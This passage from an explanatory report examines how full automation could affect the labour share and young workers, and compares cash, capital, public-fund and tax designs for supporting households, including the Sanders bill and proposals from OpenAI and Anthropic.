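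In Korinek and Suh's model, whether growth continues depends on what capital earns and what it costs. They assume that capital earns 50% a year after full automation and loses 10% to depreciation, which gives growth of 18% a year. Replacing their costs with Albrecht's cuts growth to 8.5% a year, but growth still never stops. With Albrecht's costs, it would stop if capital earned only 30%. Nobody knows what fully automated capital would earn. Obsolescence also slows growth less than it seems to, because a chip usually loses value when the same money buys a better one, so the economy's total computing power can keep growing.

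Even if capital were limited, workers might receive only a small share of income. If machines were perfect substitutes for workers and their number stopped growing at the equivalent of 99 workers for each human worker, labour would receive 1% of income.

Trammell and Patel added a clarification to their essay the day after Albrecht's post, without naming him. They wrote that full automation means that capital is abundant and machines could make every good or a close substitute for it. People might still work, and their wages might even be very high. This fits Restrepo's result but doesn't address the point about depreciation. Trammell has since questioned the premise of full automation in *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, because people want some goods, such as concerts, partly for the humans who provide them. If spending on such goods grew as fast as the economy, labour could keep a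 substantial share of income.

### Would today's owners stay in control?

In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that extreme inequality follows from Trammell and Patel's assumptions but thinks they leave the most important ones unstated: that humans will remain the main owners of capital, that they will understand and control what AI systems do with it, and that the legal system will keep respecting their property. He doubts all three. AI systems that pursue the highest returns would presumably get them, so if the law let such systems own property, their wealth would outgrow that of every human investor, including billionaires.

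Trammell and Patel say they are exploring what follows if AI leads to growth driven by capital. They argue that democracy could survive after labour lost its economic importance, but they do not show that people would keep control of much more capable AI systems. Their forecast about which humans will own the wealth therefore depends on the alignment problem being solved.

Mowshowitz also dismisses Albrecht's question about how easily capital replaces labour, because in this scenario capital has already replaced labour. That is unfair to Albrecht, who is asking whether the economy would ever reach that point. The answer matters to families who lose their pay during the transition.

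Even if people did stay in control, Mowshowitz would not mind others owning galaxies as long as he was a thousand times better off than today. He says Patel regards the inequality itself as the problem. A small payment to everyone might satisfy Mowshowitz but not Patel. Mowshowitz does accept one objection to inequality, that great wealth buys political power.

### The evidence in late 2026

American workers received 53.0% of the output of non-farm businesses in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since records began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). The figure is preliminary, and small movements from one quarter to the next mean little, because the bureau published *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* and then revised its data upwards.

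Over the latest year, output per hour rose by 2.1% and real hourly pay by 1.0%. This is a mild version of Restrepo's pattern, in which pay rises while workers' share of income falls. But the share began falling long before generative AI. Phillips (2026) reports in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* that it stood at 66.2% at the end of 1960 and has mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010. Even measured from the 1960 peak, the decline averages only 0.2 percentage points a year. At that pace, the share would take more than 250 years to reach zero, so a collapse would require a break with the trend.

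Data on young workers come closer to isolating the effect of AI. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) use payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month, with data to June 2026 in their August revision. They rank occupations by how much of the work AI could do. Since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds has fallen by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grown by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with their employment in the less exposed ones. The gap was 15% in data to July 2025.

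The decline comes mainly from firms hiring fewer young people, and it is concentrated in jobs where people use AI more to automate tasks than to help with them. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Total employment at the firms in the sample rose by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations, so there is no sign of widespread job losses. Base pay has barely responded. In Restrepo's model, wages adjust until everyone has work, but so far employers seem to be leaving entry-level jobs unfilled rather than offering them at lower pay, so a young payroll clerk may be unable to get a job even before pay falls to $2 an hour.

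Fortune (2026) reports that critics have blamed the gap on higher interest rates, overhiring by technology firms and remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap has kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and that it remains when they exclude technology firms or account for remote work. According to SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young workers in the United States and Britain.

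Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they account for the education each occupation requires, some of the trends began before generative AI, and the gap is larger in their payroll data than in national surveys. They also make no forecast. Fewer openings for young people would fit both a future in which AI replaces everyone and one in which it replaces routine work and makes experience more valuable.

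The return on capital would be a more direct test of Trammell and Patel's argument. If machines are becoming a full substitute for labour, the return should stay high as machines multiply. Phillips quotes a JPMorgan economist, Michael Feroli, who finds that American companies have been earning unusually high returns on capital. But Feroli dates the increase to the pandemic, and a few years of high profits can have many causes besides machines that can run without workers.

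## Choosing between cash, services, capital and a public fund

If wages stop supporting most households, a society that wants to support them has to decide what to give them. The family with the payroll clerk and the delivery driver is $1,730 a month short. A government could send the family that sum in cash, or house and feed it for free. It could also give the family shares that pay $1,730 a month in dividends, or keep the shares in a public fund and pass the dividends on. The family could live on any of these, but they differ in who controls the machines that earn the income, and in what the family would have left if a later government reversed the policy.

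*Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) ranks the main proposals by how much control over capital they give ordinary people. It leaves aside how the state raises the money, and how much, to compare the designs themselves.

### From gifts to off-switches

Philanthropy, in which the owners of robots give money away voluntarily, ranks last. The family has no right to the money, and the donors can stop whenever they like. Trammell and Ho imagine a sturdier version in which the owners need one another's cooperation and would withhold it from anyone who stopped giving. A falling-out among the owners could end this arrangement, and Trammell and Ho know of nobody who proposes relying on it.

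Under UBI, the family has a legal right to regular cash, and a legislature can reduce or abolish that right. If the family spends March's payment, it still receives April's. The family could get into trouble by borrowing against future payments, so the state might forbid such loans, as American law does for social security. The family influences the machines only by voting for a government that taxes and regulates the machines' owners.

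A sovereign wealth fund makes the state a shareholder as well. If an AI company moves abroad, a government that paid for UBI by taxing the company may lose the revenue, but a fund with 20% of the shares still receives 20% of the dividends and votes at shareholder meetings. The family cannot sell its part of the fund, so it can spend each dividend without reducing the next. But a legislature can redirect the dividends or spend the fund's principal.

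Under universal basic capital (UBC), the family owns the shares. At a dividend of 5% a year, it would need about $415,000 in shares to receive $1,730 a month. The money comes straight from the companies, without a budget vote. A government could still tax the dividends heavily or confiscate the shares, but it would be taking property from millions of individual owners. The family could also sell half its shares to pay a debt, which would permanently cut its dividends to $865 a month. A ban on selling would prevent this if it also stopped people from using their shares as collateral for loans.

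The highest-ranked option adds physical control to legal ownership. Each citizen would own particular equipment, fitted with a device that let the owner direct it, shut it down or destroy it. A driver who owned a robot van could stop it, much as drivers now stop work in a strike. To take this power away, a government would have to seize or disable the devices. An owner who sold the van and its switch would lose both the income and the power to stop it. Trammell and Ho admit that these "kill switches" may sound cartoonish and that putting them in critical infrastructure could be immensely dangerous. They include the idea mainly to show how far control could go.

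More individual ownership does not always mean more influence. If 40 million people share 40% of a company equally, each has a hundred-millionth of the votes and little reason to vote. A public fund with the same 40% could have a large say in who runs the company. Trammell and Ho accept that an assertive, democratically run fund might give citizens more control in this respect than UBC. Beren (2024), like Mowshowitz, doubts that owning capital would by default keep people in control if AI systems competed freely (*Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*).

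### Free services and computing credits

Universal basic services (UBS) would give the family free use of necessities. Trammell and Ho describe it as a Nordic welfare state extended to all basic needs, including food and housing. With a free flat and free food, the family would still have to pay $450 a month, which its remaining $700 of wages would cover. It could not sell its right to the services or save what it did not use. It probably could not take a smaller flat and spend the difference on a holiday either. A government could abolish a service openly or let its quality decline, and a decline in quality is harder to notice than a cut in a cash payment.

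The case for services is strongest where people cannot easily buy what they need. OpenResearch, a non-profit that ran one of the largest American trials of unconditional cash, concluded that cash alone cannot address chronic illness, a lack of childcare or the high cost of housing. Sarah Miller, who led the trial's health research, advised governments that want better health to "start with the policies that are actually about health" (Route Fifty's *Guaranteed income programs might improve people's lives, but not their health* (2024)). Housing is a harder problem than health care because making flats free does not create more land. If 100 families want the 80 flats in a popular district, giving them all cash raises the rent, and making the flats free creates a waiting list.

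Another idea is to hand out access to AI. *Why UBI won't save us from AI*, an October 2025 panel discussion, covered the "predistribution" of AI tools and capital, which means giving people the means to earn an income instead of topping up their income afterwards. One version would be a computing credit, a monthly allowance of computing power that people could use or, if the rules allowed, sell.

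A credit's value would depend on the price of computing. At $2 an hour, the price in the payroll example, 865 hours a month would be worth $1,730. The family needs rent money more than it needs computing, so it would sell most of the hours. If the price halved, the hours would be worth $865. A credit for a fixed fraction of the country's computing power would hold its value better. If capacity doubled while the price halved, a fraction that started at 865 hours would grow to 1,730 hours and still sell for $1,730.

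A credit also gives its holder less than owning capital would. Unused hours expire, and the holder owns no chips and has no vote in the company that runs them. The company could supply an older AI model for the same credit. Credits therefore look more useful for guaranteeing a basic service, such as a good tutor for the teenager, than for providing a family's main income.

### Cash or capital

Trammell and Ho compare the choice between UBI and UBC to the older debate about giving poor people cash or food stamps. A family with cash could buy voting shares, cheaper non-voting shares, bonds or a small farm. It could also buy no capital and rely on future payments. Food matters as much as economic security, yet it is not obvious that the state should choose people's food for them. Anyone who wants the state to hand out capital therefore has to explain why people should not decide for themselves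 whether to buy it. Trammell and Ho give three possible reasons.

1. **People may save too little or invest badly.** They are used to a world in which they can live by working, and may trust the state to look after them indefinitely.
2. **One person's sale can affect everybody else.** If most people sell their shares to a few rich buyers, those buyers may gain dangerous political power, even over people who kept their own shares.
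3. **The state may be able to do it more cheaply.** A public fund could buy into the private firms that are closed to small savers. It could also vote on their behalf, and the state might install off-switches faster than they could demand them.

These reasons justify different rules. If the problem is poor saving, the state could invest part of each payment by default and let people opt out. To prevent concentrated ownership, the state would have to limit sales or cap how much anyone can own, because even a sale that is sensible for the seller adds to concentration. Economies of scale justify offering a public fund, but people could still be free to take their money out.

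The case for letting people choose is that they know things about their own lives that a government does not. A parent who needs an operation may be much better off spending $50,000 on it than keeping the money in shares. But people can buy capital only if the payment leaves them with more than they need to live on. A family that is $1,730 short each month and receives exactly $1,730 has nothing left to save.

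### Four existing schemes

Governments and researchers have tried versions of cash payments and public funds, but only in economies where most people worked. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024, last revised January 2026) reports on the OpenResearch trial, which randomly assigned low-income adults aged 21 to 40 in Texas and Illinois to two groups. From November 2020 to October 2023, 1,000 people received $1,000 a month and a control group of 2,000 received $50 a month. Participants' households had an average income of about $29,900 in 2019, so the larger payment raised it by about 40%. About 96% of participants answered the last main survey, an unusually high response rate.

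Alaska has paid a yearly dividend to nearly every resident, including children, since 1982. Voters created the state's Permanent Fund after legislators quickly spent an oil windfall of nearly $900 million (Jones and Marinescu's *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (2022)). The fund invests part of the state's oil revenue and was worth $83 billion by 2025 (Juneau Empire's *Alaska’s 2025 Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025)). Dividends have ranged from $331 in 1984 to $3,284 in 2022. The 2022 payment included $662 to help with energy costs (Thiessen's *Alaska dropped over $3,000 in each resident’s bank account on Tuesday* (2022)). The 2026 payment is $1,200, including $200 for energy (Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *2026 PFD Amount* (2026)).

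Norway also invests its oil revenue in a national fund, but residents do not get a cheque. As Trammell and Ho point out, the fund pays for public services, which makes it closer to UBS. A budget guideline limits spending from the fund to its expected real return, which the government puts at 3% a year. At that rate, supporting the family's $1,730 a month would take $692,000 of assets. Norway shows that a democracy can own a lot of capital for decades without spending it all. But all Norwegians share the same fund and a large welfare state, so comparing them with one another cannot show how the fund affects their work, health, saving or politics.

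The Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians opened a casino in North Carolina in 1996. Copeland, Tong and colleagues (2022) explain in *Long-term Outcomes of Childhood Family Income Supplements on Adult Functioning* that about half of the proceeds went to members of the tribe and half to community investments. Each member received at least $5,000 a year on average, regardless of age or whether they worked. Children's money went into a trust until they finished high school. Researchers had been following 1,420 children from the tribe and neighbouring families since 1993, so they could compare the two groups before and after the payments began.

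### Effects on work

In the OpenResearch trial, the larger payment reduced labour market participation by 4.1 percentage points. Recipients worked one to two hours less a week, and their partners cut back by about as much. For each extra dollar a household received from the trial, its other income fell by about 28 cents. A household that received $950 a month more than the control group was therefore about $684 better off. People spent most of the extra time on leisure. Vivalt and colleagues found no improvement in the quality of people's jobs and no significant increase in completed degrees or new businesses.

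Smaller American trials have produced very mixed results. Corinth and Mayhew (2026), in *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots*, counted 122 American pilots between 2017 and 2025, 30 of which assigned people at random and published employment results. These 30 raised employment by 0.8 percentage points on average, but the four largest lowered it by an average of 3.2 points. Results of individual pilots ranged from a fall of 19 points to a rise of 20. Landry (2024), in *Guaranteed Income Pilots*, concludes from the average across studies that guaranteed income does not appreciably discourage work. But such an average can count a pilot with 100 recipients as heavily as one with 3,202, and pilots that reported dropouts lost an average of 37% of their participants. The larger trials deserve more weight, though one of them, in Los Angeles, lost 55%.

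Alaska's dividend is universal and permanent, so it can show effects that a trial with 1,000 recipients cannot. Jones and Marinescu compared the state with a weighted mix of other states that had resembled it before 1982. They found no effect on overall employment and a rise of 1.8 percentage points in the share of Alaskans working part-time. Earlier research on how people respond to extra income implied that employment should fall by 1.7 points. They attribute the difference to Alaskans spending their dividends locally, which creates jobs. Previous estimates suggest that this would add back about one point. The dividend, about $3,900 for an average family, may also be too small to make many people stop working. But Jones and Marinescu also cite a study of the Cherokee, whose payments were larger, that found no effect on how much people worked.

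Full automation would change what these results imply. Economists worry about people working less because it lowers output and tax revenue. If machines did nearly all the work, people working less would barely reduce either, so the drop in work in the OpenResearch trial would be a much weaker objection to UBI. Alaska's result would also be less reassuring, because spending in local shops would create few jobs if robots staffed them.

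### Effects on health and children

Extra money did little for adults' health in the OpenResearch trial. Miller, Rhodes and colleagues (2024), in *Does Income Affect Health?*, found large but temporary improvements in stress and food security. Recipients went to hospitals and dentists more often, but their physical health did not improve, and neither did their mental health after the first year. Miller and colleagues also found no effect on the health of children in the household.

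Studies of longer-lasting payments show more encouraging results for children. *What do we know about the effects of the Alaska Permanent Fund* (Guettabi, 2019), a review of research, reports that an extra $1,000 raised average birth weight by 18 grams and lowered the share of three-year-olds with obesity by 4.5 percentage points. In the four weeks after payments arrived, property crime fell by 8%, but police recorded 10% more incidents involving drugs or alcohol. Smaller, more frequent payments might reduce that increase.

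At ages 25 and 30, Cherokee people whose families had received casino money during their childhood reported about a third as many symptoms of anxiety and half as many of depression as their neighbours, after Copeland and colleagues adjusted for earlier differences. They also had better physical health and finances, but no fewer alcohol problems and no better social relationships. Akee, Copeland and colleagues found in *Parents' incomes and children's outcomes* that, among the poorest households, an extra $4,000 a year added a year of education by age 21 and made 16- and 17-year-olds 22% less likely to commit a minor crime.

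The benefits may even reach the next generation. Bruckner, Bustos and colleagues (2024), in *Intergenerational effects of a casino-funded family transfer program on educational outcomes*, studied the third-grade test scores of children whose mothers had grown up with the payments. Ten more years of payments during the mother's childhood were associated with scores about a quarter of a standard deviation higher in maths, and slightly more than that in reading. Scores in the area were falling at the time, so the payments seem to have prevented a decline more than they raised scores.

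The casino payments were not assigned at random, and the tribe's community investments could explain part of these results. Copeland and colleagues partly address this by comparing children of different ages in the same community. Children who were 9 when the study began received six years of payments before turning 18, while those who were 13 received two. The children who received payments for longer benefited more. Payments that last through childhood may therefore do more than three years of cash for adults, but the two schemes differ in too many other ways for a comparison to settle this.

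All of these payments came on top of whatever people earned, and 58% of the participants in the OpenResearch trial had a job when they enrolled. The clerk, however, would receive money in place of a career, so none of the four schemes can show whether a payment makes up for losing the routine, companionship and status of a job.

### Effects on saving

The OpenResearch trial gives some support to Trammell and Ho's worry that people would save too little. *Consumption and Household Balance Sheets* estimates that recipients spent at least $300 a month more than the control group, mostly on housing, food and cars. Their financial assets grew a little, but so did their debts, and their net worth hardly changed. People usually have more reason to save temporary payments, like the trial's, than permanent ones, so these results make it less likely that UBI recipients would gradually buy their own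 capital.

But these were young people on low incomes, many of whom had urgent uses for the money. As OpenResearch's *Key Findings* explains, spending savings on a car or a course can be a good decision, and drawing on savings in an emergency is better than borrowing. *Household Responses to Guaranteed Income* (Balakrishnan, Chan and colleagues, 2024) studied payments of about $500 a month to 695 households in Compton, California, over two years. The later version, *Design and Impact of Cash Transfers* (Balakrishnan et al., 2025), finds signs that recipients paid off debt and bought durable goods. Paying off a loan at 20% interest leaves a household better off than buying shares that return 10%.

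Evidence from Alaska also casts doubt on the idea that poor people especially need protection from careless spending. Guettabi describes a study of detailed transaction data in which the richest fifth of households spent about 70 cents of each dividend dollar on things like food and services, while the poorest fifth spent only about 10 cents. The data came from users of a personal finance website, who may be better with money than most. A regular payment can prevent poverty even if people save little of it. *A rising tide that lifts all boats* (2024) estimates that the dividend has reduced the number of Alaskans below the poverty line by 20 to 40%.

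None of the four schemes gave people shares they could sell, so there is no direct evidence on how many people would keep theirs under UBC. The Cherokee children's trusts come closest, but they paid out cash at the end of high school.

### Effects on politics

Some supporters of redistribution hope that financial security would make people more active citizens. *The Causal Effects of Income on Political Attitudes and Behavior* found that the money given in the OpenResearch trial did not affect political participation, trust in government, support for democracy or most political preferences. Recipients did not turn against work, and there is some evidence that they came to see it as more important. But the money came from a non-profit, so no election could end it. People whose whole income depended on a government payment might follow politics much more closely.

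Alaskans elect the officials who set their dividend. According to the Juneau Empire, since 2020 lawmakers have approved larger dividends in election years than in other years. But the dividend competes with public services, because the fund pays for 50 to 60% of state operations. In 2016, the governor cut the payment by nearly half during a budget crisis. The state's highest court allowed the cut the following year (Alaska Department of Law's *Alaska Supreme Court Upholds Governor's Veto* (2017)), and the dividend now needs the legislature's approval each year. A fund can therefore keep its capital while residents lose much of their income from it. Alaska's experience doesn't show whether such a payment would survive once people had no bargaining power as workers.

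Falling markets also threaten income from capital, but a public fund can smooth its payments. Jones and Marinescu describe a traditional formula for Alaska's dividend that uses the fund's average return over five years. If returns are 10% for four years and zero in the fifth, the average falls only to 8%, so the dividend drops by a fifth instead of disappearing. A family living on its own shares has to build up its own reserve for bad years.

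The table compares designs that start by giving people the same amount. The repeal entries describe what a government or donor would have to do, not how likely either is to do it.

| Design | Control over capital | Flexibility for recipients | Exposure to market falls | Ease of repeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | None | High, if donors give cash | Indirect: donors may give less | Very easy: donors just stop |
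| UBI | Only through voting | High | Indirect, through tax revenue | Easy: lawmakers cut the payment |
| UBS | Only through voting | Low | Indirect, through tax revenue | Easy: lawmakers cut services or let quality slip |
| Computing credits | Little or none | High if people can sell them | Depends on the price of computing | Easy: the issuer cuts the amount or quality |
| Sovereign wealth fund | Through the state as shareholder | High for dividends, low for services | Direct, but the fund can spread losses over years | Fairly easy: lawmakers redirect the returns |
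| UBC | As individual shareholders | High, unless the law restricts sales | Direct: each owner bears the loss | Harder: the state must tax or seize private property |
| UBC with off-switches | Legal and physical | Depends on the rules for selling | Direct, and tied to particular machines | Hardest: the state must also disable the switches |

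## Raising the money to pay for it

All of these designs except philanthropy require the state to raise money or acquire assets, and automation reduces revenue from taxes on wages, which most rich countries rely on. The payroll clerk and the delivery driver used to pay tax on two full salaries. Their household now needs $1,730 a month from the state, which collects very little tax from people like them.

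### Taxes on labour, consumption and capital

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, divide the AI transition into two stages, each of which needs a different main tax. In the first, machines do most of the work but people still consume most of what the economy produces. In the second, AI systems also use a growing share of resources, for instance by building more data centres.

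| | Labour income | Consumption | Capital income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | Main | Supporting | Supporting |
| Machines do most work | Irrelevant | Main | Supporting |
| AI systems also absorb most resources | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | Main |

Raising the rate cannot save the tax on labour. People work less as the rate rises, so beyond some point a higher rate brings in less money. In Korinek and Lockwood's model, the most the tax can raise, as a share of output, is

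*s* / (1 + ε × *s*),

where *s* is the labour share and ε measures how strongly working hours respond to take-home pay. Suppose ε is 0.5, so a 10% cut in take-home pay reduces hours by about 5%. With a labour share of 60%, the tax can raise at most 46% of output. With a labour share of 10%, it can raise 9.5%, and with 1%, about 1%. American taxes of all kinds now come to about 25% of GDP, and a tax on labour alone could not raise that much once the labour share fell below 29%. If output had grown enormously, a small share of it might still pay for today's services, but greater inequality would give governments a reason to raise more.

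A consumption tax still works at this stage because people who live on dividends or inherited money pay it whenever they spend. Korinek and Lockwood show that a constant tax of rate *t* on all spending equals a tax of *t* / (1 + *t*) on wages plus a one-time tax at that same rate on existing wealth. With a 50% consumption tax, for example, goods priced at $100 cost $150, so a third of what people spend goes to the state.

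A flat tax on spending leaves the poor better off if the revenue is shared equally among everyone. If average consumption is $60,000 a person, roughly the American figure, an extra 20% tax could fund a payment of $12,000 a year to each person. Someone who buys $10,000 worth of goods would pay $2,000 in tax and come out $10,000 ahead, while someone who buys $200,000 worth would pay $40,000 and end up $28,000 behind. These sums assume that people don't change what they buy, but a very high rate would encourage them to evade the tax or do more for themselves, such as washing dishes by hand instead of buying a dishwasher. Korinek and Lockwood think governments might then have to tax some goods more than others, and use a tax on capital income as a backup.

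In the second stage there may be little spending left to tax. If a few owners already consume as much as they want and their AI companies reinvest nearly all their income, the state can reach that income only by taxing capital.

### Why taxing capital can slow growth

Economists separate the normal return on capital, which is the minimum investors need before they will invest, from economic rent, which is anything above that. Suppose investors insist on 10% a year. A bakery that would earn exactly 10% will not open if a tax takes half of its return. An AI company that earns 40% because it has no serious rivals would still attract investors if the state took 90% of the extra 30 points, since they would keep 13%. Rents are therefore much better to tax, if officials can identify them. But a high return may only compensate for the risk of failure. Someone who backs ten companies and loses everything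 on nine needs a large gain on the tenth.

A tax on the normal return takes a larger share of people's savings the longer they save. If $100 earns 10% a year for 30 years, it grows to $1,745. A 40% tax on each year's return cuts the total to $574, so the saver loses about two thirds of what the money would have bought. A consumption tax takes the same share whether people spend now or in 30 years, which is why Korinek and Lockwood prefer it while it still works.

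In a fully automated economy, taxing capital owners could have a large effect on growth. Suppose capital earns 10% a year, its owners reinvest 90% of what remains after tax, and households spend all the tax revenue. The table starts with $100 of capital.

| Tax on the return | Annual growth of capital | Revenue in the first year | Capital after 50 years | Revenue after 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
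| 0% | 9% | $0 | $7,436 | $0 |
| 20% | 7.2% | $2 | $3,234 | $65 |
| 50% | 4.5% | $5 | $903 | $45 |

The 50% tax raises more for about 36 years, and then the 20% tax overtakes it. People who own no capital do better under either tax than under none, so slower growth doesn't justify leaving capital untaxed, though it is a reason to choose the rate carefully. The state could invest some of the revenue in a public fund, which would offset part of the slowdown.

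Korinek and Lockwood treat setting the tax rate in the second stage as a problem of how much to harvest from a growing stock of capital. In the simplest version of their model, the best rate depends only on how impatient people are, and is about 4% of the AI systems' capital each year. It rises to about 11% if capital would otherwise grow by 20% a year and people dislike large differences between their consumption now and later, because they then want more now in expectation of being much richer later. The model assumes that a government can collect the tax from AI systems that own all the capital, so it doesn't apply if people have already lost control.

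### Who bears the tax and where capital goes

Today, workers bear part of a tax on capital. If the tax leads a delivery firm to buy fewer vans, the firm needs fewer drivers and their pay falls. Korinek and Lockwood point out that in the second stage, additional capital no longer raises the general public's earnings. The tax would then fall mainly on the owners of capital and on anyone who would later have received payments from a larger economy.

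A country that taxes capital on its own also risks driving it away. Suppose an automated factory earns a 10% return before tax. A 50% tax at home leaves its owner with 5%, and a 10% tax across the border leaves 9%. A factory that depends on skilled local workers might stay anyway, but one that needs only land, power and raw materials can go wherever those are available. The country would then lose the factory as well as the revenue. This is the case for coordinating the tax worldwide, as Trammell and Patel want. Coordination is difficult because countries can attract factories by staying out, and they gain more from doing so as the tax elsewhere rises.

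Governments can avoid some of this by taxing the AI goods and services that households buy instead of the machines that produce them. A levy of $100 a month on every robot van would raise the cost of all deliveries, including those between businesses, and firms would buy fewer vans. A sales tax on home deliveries would apply only to final customers, and the company could not escape it by registering abroad. Korinek and Lockwood would likewise tax AI-generated text and images when a household buys them, but would mostly leave taxes on computing hardware and robots until the second stage. A robot tax could also help earlier by encouraging firms to develop tools that make workers more productive, though this stops working once labour is worth very little.

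### Land and other bases that cannot move

Owners can't move land abroad, and taxing land does not reduce the amount of it. Suppose $1,500 of the family's $1,800 rent pays for the location and $300 pays for the building. An 80% tax on the $1,500 would raise $1,200 a month. The landlord could not pass this on, because the rent is already as high as tenants will pay and the tax takes no flats off the market. Landlords could eventually pass on a tax on the building, because it would lead them to build less.

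Korinek and Lockwood say such taxes can raise only limited revenue today. How much the taxes could raise after automation depends on how easily people can replace land with other goods. In the earlier example where manufactured output rose 100-fold, land accounted for 99% of spending with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, and 9% with an elasticity of 2. An 80% tax on land's income would raise about 79% of total income in the first case and 7% in the second. A land tax would therefore raise the most when land is hard to replace, which is also when high rents leave people without land most in need of the money. But a sudden tax would cut the value of ordinary family homes, which makes it hard to pass.

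Other possible tax bases include radio spectrum, orbital slots for satellites, rare earth deposits and datasets that nobody can recreate. The supply of some of these can grow. Companies find new rare earth deposits when searching is profitable, for example, so a heavy tax on deposits could reduce supply. AI companies might also earn large monopoly rents, and most of the proposals that politicians and AI companies made in 2026 targeted that income in some form.

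### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Sanders propose

OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) lists policy ideas that the company calls "intentionally early and exploratory". One is a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen, including people with no investments, "a stake in AI-driven economic growth" (Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026)). By July, Sam Altman had discussed a more specific version with the Trump administration, in which OpenAI and every other leading American developer would each give 5% of their shares to a fund resembling Alaska's. Tom's Hardware puts OpenAI's 5% at $42.6 billion, based on the $852 billion valuation from its March funding round.

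Anthropic's proposals depend more on taxes. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that if AI permanently reduces demand for labour, a large part of the workforce will probably need long-term income support. He suggests funding a basic income through taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax, and mentions universal capital accounts as another option. He does not propose a rate. A well-known weakness of capital gains taxes is that owners generally pay only when they sell, so they can defer the tax for decades by holding their shares.

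A companion page, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, ties its recommendations to the level of unemployment. At about 5%, it recommends letting existing public investment accounts, which can now hold only index funds, own stakes in AI companies. For unprecedented levels of unemployment, it recommends seeking new tax revenue and considering a basic income, sovereign wealth funds and shared equity, though Anthropic says it is less certain about what to do in that case. The company also says it is willing to help pay for the responses it recommends, and has committed $350 million to research and a fellowship programme.

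Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a much larger proposal, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, on 18 June 2026. It would tax companies that take in more than $200 million a year from large AI models, AI data centres, the chips and equipment for them, or advanced robotics. They would pay in newly issued shares until the government held half of each company. A firm with a billion shares would issue another billion to the government, halving its existing owners' stake. Companies with other lines of business would first have to separate them from AI, within 90 days according to a summary of the bill. The summary also describes rules to stop companies from moving offshore to avoid the tax.

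The fund could spend 5% of its average market value each year on direct payments and on things like health care, education and housing. Seven commissioners would cast its votes and choose its representatives on company boards. They would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. The directors they chose could pursue these goals even at the expense of profit.

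OpenAI and Anthropic have a commercial interest in which of these proposals is adopted. Giving up 5% of a company costs its owners far less than giving up 50%, and a government that owns shares has a reason to protect their value. In *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, Zuckerman (2026) suggests that the two companies may want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own struggle to make a profit. Korinek, whose paper with Lockwood favours some forms of public equity, now works at Anthropic. This is a good reason to check the sums independently, though it doesn't make the proposals wrong.

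### How much a public stake would pay

Sanders's office estimates that the bill would create a $7 trillion fund at current valuations (*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*). The table divides the payouts equally among 340 million people. Most rows use a 4% payout rate because a fund that pays out less is more likely to keep its value.

| Fund | Size | Payout rate | Per person, per year |
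|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of OpenAI | $42.6 billion | 4% | $5 |
| 5% of all the companies in Sanders's estimate | $700 billion | 4% | $82 |
| 50% of those companies | $7 trillion | 4% | $824 |
| 50% of those companies | $7 trillion | 5% | $1,029 |
| Enough to close the family's gap | $59 trillion | 4% | $6,920 |
| Enough for $1,000 a month | $102 trillion | 4% | $12,000 |

At the 4% rate, Sanders's fund would give the family of three $206 a month, or about 12% of the $1,730 it needs. Paying everyone $12,000 a year would take a fund almost 15 times as large. If the shares in Sanders's fund rose in value by 5% a year after payouts and inflation, and the population stayed the same, the fund would reach that size in about 55 years. It would take 28 years at 10% growth and 15 years at 20%.

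Higher share prices alone would not be enough, because somebody has to produce what the recipients buy. Payments of $12,000 to everyone would cost about $4.1 trillion a year. If the fund owned half of the companies' shares and covered this from dividends, the companies would have to pay out $8.2 trillion, because private shareholders would receive as much as the fund. That is 27% of an annual output of $30 trillion, which is roughly America's today. If output tripled, it would be 9%. A large basic income from AI shares is therefore plausible if AI makes the whole economy several times larger and AI companies keep a good part of the gain.

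Even the first payments could be difficult to fund. A 5% payout from $7 trillion is $350 billion, which would require $700 billion in dividends. Fortune (2026) reports that Elon Musk's xAI lost $6.4 billion in 2025 on revenue of $3.2 billion, and that Anthropic was only just on course for its first profitable quarter. Chipmakers would do better, but Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute told Semafor that he expects no normal dividends from AI companies "for a very long time". The bill does not allow payouts that would require the fund to sell shares. According to Roll Call, Sanders said the money would come from dividends and acknowledged that many AI companies do not make a profit. Selling a few shares each year would produce cash sooner but shrink the fund's stake.

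### Objections to public ownership

A tax paid in shares avoids the common problem of having to value a company before taxing it, because the government takes half of the shares whatever they are worth. But the size of the payouts depends on valuations, and for companies that are not on the stock market the bill relies on recent transactions or appraisals. If the fund lost half its value, a payment of $824 would fall to $412, and the people relying on it would bear that loss. Sanders's office says that the companies would bear the losses and not the federal government, and it is true that the government would have paid nothing for the shares. The bill averages values over only one year, so it would cushion a crash less than Alaska's traditional five-year formula.

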